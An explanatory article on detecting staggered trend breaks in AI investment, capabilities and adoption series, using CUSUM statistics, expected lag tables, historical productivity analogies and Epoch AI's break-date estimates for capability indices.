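# Staggered breaks: detecting an AI trend change that reaches investment, capabilities and adoption at different times

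## How a change in AI progress can reach different measures at different times

The statistical series that researchers use to follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into three groups. Inputs are the money, chips and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) that developers put into AI. Capabilities are what the finished models can do. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Adoption is how much people and firms use the models and with what effect, measured for instance by a chatbot's weekly users.

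The groups are linked because investment pays for chips, developers use the chips to train models, and better models attract users. Each step takes time, since data centres are slow to build and a firm that buys an AI tool has to rearrange its work around it. A lasting change in the pace of AI progress may therefore show up in spending well before it shows up in productivity. The sketch below uses invented dates. Each character represents one month, with a dash for the old growth rate and a plus sign for a new, faster one.

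```
inputs        ------++++++++++++++++++++++++++++++
capabilities  ---------------+++++++++++++++++++++
adoption      ---------------------------+++++++++
```

Inputs speed up in month 7, capabilities in month 16 and adoption in month 28. The lag from inputs to capabilities is nine months, and the lag from capabilities to adoption is twelve. An analyst who looks in month 20 finds inputs and capabilities on new trends and adoption still on its old one, and has to decide whether the change will reach adoption later or not at all.

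### Breaks and the log scale

A break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series, as distinct from noise around an unchanged trend. After a break in level, the series jumps and then keeps growing at its old rate, as it would if a survey started counting a group of users it had left out. After a break in growth rate, the series follows a steeper or flatter path without jumping. Suppose the logarithm of a series follows the line a + g·t, where t is time and g is the growth rate, and a break occurs at time T. A break in level changes the line to a + δ + g·t, where δ is the size of the jump. A break in growth rate changes it to a + g·t + c·(t − T), where c is the change in growth rate, so the gap from the old trend starts at zero and widens.

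The logarithm matters because many AI series grow by a roughly constant percentage. A series that doubles every year might run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Its yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so on an ordinary scale it seems to accelerate, and a test for a change of slope will detect one even though the growth rate hasn't changed. In base-2 logarithms the same series is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. If the doubling time falls from a year to six months, the slope rises from 1 to 2, and the bend is easy to see. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes logarithms before fitting a straight line to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The paper uses a stricter version with an 80% success rate.

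Some series don't need a log scale. Ho and colleagues find that their capability score, the ECI, already rises in a straight line over time and closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). An analyst who logs the time horizon should therefore leave the ECI as it is. A share, such as the percentage of adults who use AI, cannot pass 100%, so it flattens on a log scale even when nothing new has happened.

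### Three patterns that look alike

When several series break at the same date, they have a common break. For example, if a developer released a much better model, free to everyone, on a single day, the top benchmark scores and the number of users could both jump that week. When related series break at different dates, the breaks are staggered. If the earlier change helps cause the later one, the staggered breaks are also an example of propagation. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (Kurt and Wang, 2017) gives two examples from outside AI: a crack that spreads through a bridge past one sensor after another, and a disease that reaches the members of a population at different times.

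Work by Ho and colleagues suggests how a change in AI inputs would affect capabilities. Their capability score C depends on training compute F through C = k·log F + b, where b is the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averages 0.168, and better algorithms add about 0.30 points a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it adds 0.168 × log 4, or 0.23 points, so the score rises by 0.53 points a year in total. If compute growth jumps to eightfold a year, the total rises to 0.65. The slope of log compute has then increased by half, but the slope of capabilities by only about a fifth. The estimate of k is uncertain, ranging from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, but for any of these values a large break in inputs produces a smaller break in capabilities, which is harder to detect. The change could also start with algorithms, if AI systems that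 help with AI research speed up algorithmic progress with no prior change in compute.

Unrelated breaks can also fall close together. Investors might put more money into data centres because interest rates fell, and half a year later capabilities might start improving faster because someone found a training method that needs little extra compute. The dates would look as if the break had propagated from investment to capabilities. In an intermediate case, one outside event moves two series with different delays, so the breaks are staggered although neither caused the other.

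*Quickest Change Detection of a Markov Process Across a Sensor Array* (Raghavan and Veeravalli, 2008) uses a single probability to describe both common breaks and breaks that spread from one series to the next. Once a series has broken, the change passes to the next series with that fixed probability in each period. If the probability is 1, the breaks coincide. If it is 0.1, the average lag is nine periods, and if it is 0, the second series never breaks. Analysts have only noisy estimates of the break dates, so estimation error can make a common break look staggered or hide a short lag. Matching dates are also weak evidence of a common break. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgement about experiments, the best-fitting break falls on the same day in two related measures but is statistically significant in only one.

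### Detecting a break in one series

The standard tool for catching a break as the data arrive is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control in factories. It detects a shift in the mean of a series. To detect a break in growth rate, we therefore take the month-to-month change in the logged series, subtract its usual average and divide by its usual standard deviation. The result, x, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before the break, and a different mean, d, after it. If a series usually grows by 10% a month, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and its growth rises to 15%, then d = 1.

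Each new observation gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio: the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is after the break than before it. For normally distributed data the two probability densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − d)²/2), and the logarithm of their ratio simplifies to

ℓ(x) = d·x − d²/2.

When d = 1, the score is x − 0.5. An observation of 2 scores 1.5, so it is about 4.5 times as probable after the break as before. An observation of 0 scores −0.5. Before the break, x averages 0, so the score averages −d²/2. After the break, x averages d, so the score averages d² − d²/2 = d²/2. A running total of the scores therefore falls by d²/2 per period on average before the break and rises at the same rate after it.

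The CUSUM adds one more rule. Whenever the total would go negative, it goes back to zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)).

W triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. The reset is there because a negative total means only that recent data look normal, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*. Without the reset, five years of normal data would build up a large negative total, which a real break would have to offset before triggering an alarm.

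A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives a small simulated example of a CUSUM with d = 1 and a threshold of 5. The true mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. The sum is 0, 0.74, 0.49, 2.13, 0.67, 0.14 and 0.14 over the first seven observations, then climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91. The alarm comes at the twelfth observation, the fifth at the new mean. No single observation lies more than three standard deviations from the old mean, so checking each one separately against that limit would have raised no alarm.

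*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that for high thresholds the average time between a break and its alarm, called the detection delay, is about the threshold divided by the drift. With d = 1 the drift is 0.5, so a threshold of 5 gives a delay of about 5 / 0.5 = 10 periods. The textbook chapter's numerical calculation gives 10.38. Checking only for single points beyond three standard deviations takes 44 periods on average to detect the same shift. The CUSUM is much slower when the break is smaller than expected. If the true shift is 0.5 and the score is still x − 0.5, the sum has no upward drift and crosses the threshold only through chance swings, which takes 38 periods on average.

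The length of each period matters as much as the number of periods. Ten periods last ten months in a monthly series but two and a half years in a quarterly one, and much economic data is quarterly.

An alarm is also a poor guide to the break date. Bourazas gives a simple estimate, which puts the break just after the sum was last zero. In the textbook example, the sum was last zero at the first observation, so the estimated break is the second observation, six periods before the real one. In a monthly series, that error would be six months, or two thirds of the nine-month lag in the sketch above.

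### False alarms against delay

Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but lets noise cause more false alarms. The next table shows this trade-off for a CUSUM that watches for increases with d = 1. The thresholds and the time between false alarms come from Bourazas, and the delays are based on the statistician David Siegmund's approximation, which Bourazas gives.

| Threshold | Average periods between false alarms | Average detection delay (periods) |
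|---|---|---|
| 2.225 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 2.849 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 3.502 | 200 | 7.4 |
| 4.389 | 500 | 9.1 |
| 5.071 | 1,000 | 10.5 |

Each doubling of the time between false alarms adds less than a period and a half of delay, a small increase, but the amount depends heavily on the size of the break. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that, for rare false alarms, the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between them, divided by the average score after the break. For d = 0.25 that average is only 0.03, and every doubling adds about 22 periods. When the analyst knows both distributions, no procedure has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM for the same rate of false alarms.

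Xie and colleagues also show the trade-off between detection speed and false alarms on a single simulated series with a tiny break, d = 0.1, at observation 500. A threshold of 2 detects the break after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would be faster, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky, since the average delay with a drift of 0.005 per observation is in the hundreds. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), on the statistician Gary Lorden's work in this field, describes using a low threshold as being "trigger-happy".

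Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark results in which capabilities suddenly began to improve twice as fast. They fitted two straight lines with an estimated break date and counted a detection when the second slope was sufficiently steeper than the first. Under moderate noise, this method detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst settings. They recommend it as a flag for further investigation, which seems right because it is quick but often gives false positives.

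The figures in the table also assume that each observation is independent of the last. This is rarely true of economic series, because good months tend to follow good months. Bourazas reports that when half of each deviation carries over into the next period, a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 periods produces one in 38. The usual remedy is to model the carry-over first and then run the CUSUM on the model's prediction errors.

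### Why analysts pool series

When a break is weak and the series is short and noisy, any threshold gives either too many false alarms or too long a delay. Combining series helps by adding evidence in each period. If three independent series break at the same date, their scores can be added together. With d = 1 in each, the combined sum rises by 1.5 per period instead of 0.5, so it reaches a threshold of 5 in three or four periods instead of ten, with false alarms only slightly more frequent. The gain matters most when breaks are faint. At d = 0.5, the threshold-over-drift rule gives a delay of 40 periods for one series and about 13 for three. The gain is smaller when the series share noise, for example because the same news moves all of them.

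Pooling within one group of series is already routine. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, partly because a single benchmark can't track a long trend once models approach full marks. In their simulations, an acceleration was detected 27% faster when every model took part in it than when only a quarter did, which suggests that the benefit of pooling depends on how widely the change is shared.

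Pooling across inputs, capabilities and adoption depends on the same condition, and the delays between the groups make it harder to meet. In months 7 to 15 of the sketch, with d = 1 throughout, inputs add 0.5 a month to the combined sum. Capabilities and adoption are still on their old trends and each subtract 0.5, so the sum keeps drifting down by 0.5 a month after the change has begun.

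## Setting the expected order and lags before looking at the data

Letting each series break at its own time can stop the combined sum from drifting down, but a monitor that accepts any lag will often mistake noise for a sequence of breaks. Suppose inputs have broken while capabilities and adoption are still on their old trends. The analyst watches both with the lowest threshold in the table above, which produces a false alarm about once every 50 periods. In monthly data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a series over w months is roughly 1 − exp(−w/50). That chance is 11% if the analyst named a six-month window in advance, compared with 51% if they accept any alarm over the next three years. If the noise in the two series is independent, the chance of a false alarm in both is about 1% with the six-month window and 26% with the three-year one.

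Analysts also need to set the expected order in advance, because three series can break in six different orders and most of them can be plausibly explained afterward. If adoption breaks first, for example, one could argue that revenue from users paid for the chips. Writing down "inputs, then capabilities, then adoption" beforehand gives the analyst a prediction that the data could show to be wrong.

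The longest acceptable lag is easy to leave out, but without it the prediction can't be proved wrong. If productivity figures show no visible AI effect, AI may be doing nothing for productivity, or the effect may be ten years away. A written limit sets a date for the analyst to abandon the second explanation.

Each entry should also name two exact data series, because "investment" can mean an order, an invoice or a finished building, and these can be years apart. Each lag below is the time between the break in one series and the break in the other, excluding detection and reporting delays.

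### From spending to working data centres

Five large cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Spending on a new data centre adds no training compute until the site opens, and construction takes one to three years, according to *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (Mercer, 2026). A New Mexico site that OpenAI is due to use fits that range. It was under construction in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will hold the equivalent of about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in the last quarter of 2028.

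Power equipment can take longer to arrive than a data centre takes to build. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large transformers take 128 weeks on average from order to delivery, against roughly two years to construct a data centre. These jobs run in parallel, so the lag is the length of the longest one, not their sum. A developer who starts the building and orders the transformer on the same day can open after about two and a half years. Chips affect the opening date only if they take longer than everything else.

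Some companies order early to shorten the wait. Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before it signed the agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity. New grid infrastructure can lengthen the wait, and Mercer gives a range of five to 15 years for it. Developers can avoid some of that wait by choosing sites with spare grid capacity or generating their own power, so five years seems a more useful upper limit for the industry as a whole.

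The choice of investment series can matter more than any of these details. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, two thirds of it for IT equipment and one third for the building and its power supply. Suppose the developer spreads the building money evenly over the two years before opening and the equipment money evenly over the last six months. On average, the building money is then spent 12 months before opening and the equipment money three months before. Weighted by cost, the average is 12 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3, or six months. A break in total capital spending might therefore come only six months before a break in working compute, even though construction starts two years before opening. The spending dates are invented, but developers have good reason to buy chips late because chips go out of date quickly.

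### From compute to a released model

The developer then has to train, test and release a model. Companies rarely publish full timetables, so the ranges here are assumptions: two to 12 months for training and one to eight months from the end of training to release, each with a central value of four months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022, but one case that old is a weak guide to 2026.

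With these central values, a break in capabilities should come about 14 months after a break in capital spending (6 + 4 + 4) and about 38 months after a break in construction starts (30 + 4 + 4). Both lags describe the same build-out. An analyst who applied one series' lag to the other would look for the capabilities break two years too early or too late.

### From a released model to changed work

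For someone who already uses a chatbot, the lag can be close to zero, because the provider can put the new model into the same product. An organisation takes longer because it has to approve the purchase, check the product's security, train staff and often reorganise the work.

*More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied UK firms with at least ten employees. In 2023, 8.6% of the sampled firms used AI in their processes, and another 9.2% had tested it but did not use it. Firms with better management scores in 2020 were more likely to use AI in 2023, and this link was stronger for AI than for the other technologies in the survey, such as cloud computing and robotics. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that AI takes more organising than most software. In a separate official survey, 24% of the smallest firms and 44% of the largest had adopted AI in 2025.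 A national adoption figure averages over firms that start at different times, so a sudden jump in capabilities may appear in it as a gradual change in trend.

AI use has since become common, but reorganisation of work lags behind. In October 2026, the Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reported that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, 46% have got beyond pilot projects and only a quarter have reorganised their work to take advantage of it. Bytes, a technology company, commissioned the research. The delay is visible in software, where developers with AI tools produce more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it.

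The choice of series also matters. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the output of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model writes. Output rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among firms that had adopted the product by June 2025. About half of the growth therefore came from existing customers, which a count of customers would not have shown. Token counts can instead overstate growth in use, because they also rise if models write longer answers. OpenAI employed or paid all five authors.

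Regulation and liability slow adoption in some industries. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that companies are putting off major changes over security concerns, and that banks worry about hacks and about paying for an AI agent's mistakes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the lag from invention to widespread use can last decades in safety-critical uses.

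Measured durations for reorganisation are hard to find. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) assumes that a firm bears most of its costs in the first 12 to 18 months and gains value over 24 to 42 months. These numbers were chosen to fit economic theory, so they are only placeholders until someone measures the actual durations.

### What happened with electricity and computers

Older technologies have longer records. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under a factory's ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The first factories to electrify kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a Connecticut textile mill where a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, engineers gave each machine its own motor and no longer had to line machines up beneath the shafts.

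Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Electric motors supplied under 0.5% of US factory power at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed half around 1920 and reached 78% in 1929. On the index that Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.1% to 1.4% a year in each decade from 1889 to 1919, then by 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929.

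The productivity break came 36 years after the first factory motor, 20 years after motors reached 5% of factory power, and at about the time they passed half. A claim that "electricity took 40 years" therefore means little without a starting point. In *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David, who had compared the computer with the electric dynamo in 1990, ties the productivity surge of the 1920s to the spread of separate motors for each machine. The decade also followed a world war, so electrification may not explain the whole surge.

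Computers followed a similar path. They provided 0.56% of the services of US business equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. The economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Growth in US output per hour then rose by about a percentage point in the second half of the 1990s, roughly 16 years after 1979 and ten years after 1985.

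Economists also used statistical tests to identify such changes. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews tests for a break of unknown timing and applies them to US labour productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. Suppose an analyst notices a bend at 1995 and runs an ordinary test for a break in that year. The test assumes the date was chosen without looking at the data, so it finds breaks too often. Tests for unknown timing search all the candidate dates and require stronger evidence to compensate. A lag chosen after looking at the data needs the same correction. Durable-goods manufacturing includes computer makers, so a break there could come from better computer production, even if the firms that use computers have not yet become more productive.

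### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation for these slow starts. A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls to 95 units, and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the five workers are building something valuable. The next year they return to production, the new process makes everyone 10% more productive, and output reaches 110 units. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16%. Official statistics first omit the investment and then record its results as a sudden gain in efficiency.

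For a whole economy, the gap between measured and true productivity growth is

gap = s·(g − i) + (1 − s)·c·u.

Here g is measured productivity growth, s is the share of total output that goes into this uncounted investment, and i is the growth rate of that investment. The stock of new processes and skills grows at rate u and earns income equal to a fraction c of measured output. The first term is negative while the investment is growing fast, and the second is positive and becomes important later.

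Suppose, with invented numbers, that early on s is 3%, i is 40%, c is 1.5% and u is 30%. If measured growth is 1%, the gap is −0.7 percentage points, so true growth is about 1.7%. Years later, s is 5%, i has slowed to 5%, c has risen to 5% and u is 10%. The gap is now +0.3 percentage points, so measured growth of 1% means true growth of about 0.7%.

The plan should include the expected sign of each break as well as its lag. When firms adopt AI on a large scale, measured productivity growth may slow before it speeds up. A CUSUM set to detect only increases would stay near zero through the dip and then raise an alarm at the upturn, possibly years after firms had changed how they work.

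Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the true level of US productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, with software the largest source of the J-curve effect. They infer the uncounted investment from stock-market values, so the estimates are too high if investors overvalued these firms. The gap was still widening decades after software became common, so it is hard to infer a fixed lag from the curve. The effects they found for AI were small but growing. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports, using 2025 US Census Bureau data, that early adopters of industrial AI suffered disruption at first and that most improved later.

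### Will AI's lags be shorter?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They treat such lags as open to change and ask whether drug testing itself could become faster.

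Experience with computers somewhat supports the view that lags don't shrink much. David argues that the fair comparison is with the motors that drove individual tools and machines, although electrification seems slower at first. Those motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and the equivalent figure for computers from 1979 to 1997 is 26.4%. The computer data end in 1992, however, and David extrapolated the rest at a slower rate, so the match is less exact than it looks. Up to 1992 the growth was about 31% a year, which is faster than electrification but not dramatically so.

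By contrast, Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in productivity data, against 15 for computers. Messer founded an AI company, Collective[i], and reports that its customers see results in weeks. That is a vendor's account of its own clients, but uptake has been fast. The sevenfold growth over nine months that Chatterji and colleagues found is a doubling every 3.2 months, while David's 26% a year is a doubling every three years. This comparison overstates AI's relative speed because it sets one young product against a whole economy's equipment.

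A better argument for short lags is that much of the supporting equipment is already in place. To electrify, factories had to buy motors and rebuild, but three quarters of the UK firms that Coyle and colleagues studied already used cloud computing in 2023. Unlike electric motors, AI may also help with the reorganisation, for example by drafting new procedures or rewriting old software.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different links in mind. Uptake can be very fast while reorganisation stays slow, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits that pattern. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that, in data up to 2025, large US firms with deeper AI adoption did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. Peck notes that AI isn't clearly visible in overall US productivity figures either. This doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect to see little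 in 2026 if the lag began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Messer's range would then run from late 2027 to late 2030, and a lag like that of computers would end around 2038.

### Links that a change can skip

Better algorithms can raise capabilities with no earlier break in inputs. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms contribute 0.30 of the 0.53 points a year by which their capability score rises. If algorithmic progress sped up by half, the slope would rise to 0.68, slightly more than the 0.65 that would result if the growth of log compute sped up by half. A change that starts with algorithms would therefore be at least as visible in capabilities as one that starts with spending. The plan should allow for this from the start, so that the analyst doesn't have to explain away a capabilities break with no input break before it.

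A developer can also avoid construction by leasing an existing data centre, although Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many older facilities need extensive refits before they can run AI hardware. A price cut can raise adoption with no change in what models can do.

Investment can also raise GDP directly, because data-centre construction counts towards GDP as it happens, as Messer points out. GDP growth can therefore rise in the same quarter as spending, before anyone has used a new model. Imported chips don't add to GDP, which reduces the effect, but it could still be large. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US build-out would require investment of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. An analyst who treats GDP as an adoption series could mistake this rise for a common break. Output per hour is a better measure of adoption, although a building boom can affect it too.

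The table gives the expected lag for each link. A change that starts with algorithms can skip any of the first four rows.

| Link | Shortest | Central | Longest | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction start to working data centre | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5 years | Mercer; Global Data Center Hub | Fair. Trade-press figures; new grid infrastructure can take up to 15 years |
| Capital spending to working data centre | 0 | 6 months | 2 years | Calculation from the cost shares of Van Nieuwerburgh | Weak. Depends on assumed purchase dates |
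| Working data centre to trained model | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months | Assumption | Weak |
| Trained model to release | 1 month | 4 months | 8 months | Assumption; GPT-4 took 7 months | Weak |
| Release to regular use | 0 | 3 months | 18 months | Assumption; shortest for existing chatbot users, longest for organisations | Weak |
| Regular use to gains within a firm | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* | Weak. A modelling assumption; safety-critical uses may take decades |
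| Early business use to faster national productivity growth | 5 years | 15 years | 36 years | Messer for the shortest; computers for the central; electricity for the longest, from Devine | Mixed. The shortest is a vendor's forecast, and the other two rest on one historical case each |

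## Dating the break in each AI series

To compare actual lags with expected ones, an analyst needs a date for each break and its margin of error. The capabilities data come closest to providing both, because Epoch AI has estimated when the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster. Most figures for inputs and adoption are average growth rates over a chosen period, which don't show when growth changed pace.

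### Inputs: a surge in 2023, then slower growth

Capital spending by the five large cloud companies grew by about a third a year on average between 2020 and 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's totals, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will roughly double in 2026. Growth sped up at some point, but two annual totals and a projection can't show when. Quarterly company filings could, since they cover 27 quarters from the start of 2020 to September 2026. But they also include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, which would make the break harder to date.

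The clearest change in chip sales is a slowdown in growth around the start of 2024, at about the time capabilities began to speed up. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. It gives growth rates for the two periods but does not estimate a break date.

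Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock has to fall towards that rate, because recent purchases will come to make up most of the stock. That takes time, so a test on the stock would date the slowdown later than a test on sales would.

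Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Doubling every five months is about 5.3-fold growth a year. The figure is a single average from a 2025 report, so it can't show any change since then.

Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These increases don't show that total inputs have sped up, because individual companies can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips.

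A change of measure can also create a false break. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who switched from raw computing power to agent capacity halfway through a series would see its log slope rise by 60%, even with no change in the chips.

Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that the computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would have risen by only about 26% in a quarter. This could be the start of a break, but the data cover only one quarter and one supplier.

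### Capabilities: the 2024 acceleration

The most detailed estimate of a break date covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI kept the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. It tried 5,000 break dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the sample, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.85.

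They then repeated the fit on new datasets drawn at random from the original one, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all. This procedure, called a bootstrap, gave a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the break date, and from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up. The interval for the date is 17 months wide, which is longer than the 14-month lag expected between capital spending and capabilities.

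The evidence that a break occurred is moderate. The researchers compared the two-line model with a single line on two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which score how closely a model fits the data and add a penalty for extra parameters. The two-line model scored better on both. The AIC difference was 5.2, which makes the two-line model about 13.5 times as well supported as the single line (exp(5.2/2)).

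With only 17 points, that ratio overstates the support for the broken line. The usual small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to each AIC score, where n is the number of points and k is the number of parameters (two for the single line, four for the broken one). This cuts the ratio to about 4.

The two-line model also had the better AIC in 90% of resampled datasets. This doesn't mean the break has a 90% chance of being real. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a similar method often detected accelerations that weren't there.

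### Eight curves on four metrics

Curves other than two straight lines can also describe faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. WeirdML V2 is a coding benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

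Of the eight curves, one is a straight line, one is a line that may bend once, and one fits separate lines to reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and to all other models. The other five speed up smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, a + b/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at the date t₀.

The researchers judged each curve by how well it predicted scores that were not used to fit it. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to data up to June 2024, measured the errors over the following months, then added one observation and repeated the process. Their main measure was the error within six months. They ran the comparison on four versions of the data, and their broad conclusions held in all four.

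Progress sped up on three of the four metrics. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and other models gave the best predictions, with a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

WeirdML V2 may show no acceleration because developers trained their models on other kinds of task. The three metrics that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. These tasks suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If so, different capabilities may have sped up at different times, starting with checkable tasks. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its trend could have broken without the test detecting it.

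The report calls its ranking of the curves approximate, not a formal statistical test. Several of the smooth curves did nearly as well as the top-ranked one, which makes it hard to date a break. A quadratic curve, for example, gets steeper every month and has no break. If progress had followed one, the two-line method would still have produced a date, probably near the middle of the 2021–2025 sample. That midpoint is December 2023, only four months before the estimated break.

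### A jump can look like an earlier bend

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In an analysis of data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models. The slopes are 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. Because Epoch AI sorted the models by type, it assumed the date of this break rather than estimating it.

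Their figures suggest why the earlier study may have dated the break too early. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other line is at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals almost nine months of progress at the old pace. If extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

A method that forces its two lines to meet can't show a jump. The steeper line has to start early enough to reach the higher level, which moves the estimated break date back towards the crossing point. This could explain both the April estimate and an interval that ends 24 days before the release of o1-mini. A model that allowed a jump might well put the break in September.

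### Which models, from what start and by which date

Both studies use only models that set a record. This keeps small, cheap models out of the trend, but it leaves few points, and one strong model can hold the record for a long time. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus almost a year later, was only 126.5. Using every release would give far more data, but the average would depend on how many small models Epoch happened to test. A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so one version of the data in Epoch AI's comparison of curves has an interpolated value for every day.

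The sample's start date affects the estimated slope before the break. GPT-4 was a high point, so a trend that starts there looks slow afterwards. This is probably one reason the slope before the break is 6 points a year in the later study and 8.3 in the earlier one, which starts in 2021.

The choice between release dates and training dates also affects the estimated break. If the delay between training and release were the same for every model, using training dates would move the break earlier by that delay and leave the slopes unchanged. A changing delay alters the slopes too. In an invented example, a developer trains models over 24 months while the delay shrinks from eight months to two. The releases span only 18 months, so progress looks a third faster although nothing has changed in training. That apparent speed-up is as large as the one at the low end of Epoch's interval.

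### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024 and gives no interval for it. The size of the acceleration again depends on where the sample starts. The longest horizon in the data rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, doubling every 239 days. It then rose to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 121 days, which is twice as fast. If the sample starts instead with GPT-2 in November 2019, the earlier doubling time is about 190 days and the speed-up is only 1.6-fold.

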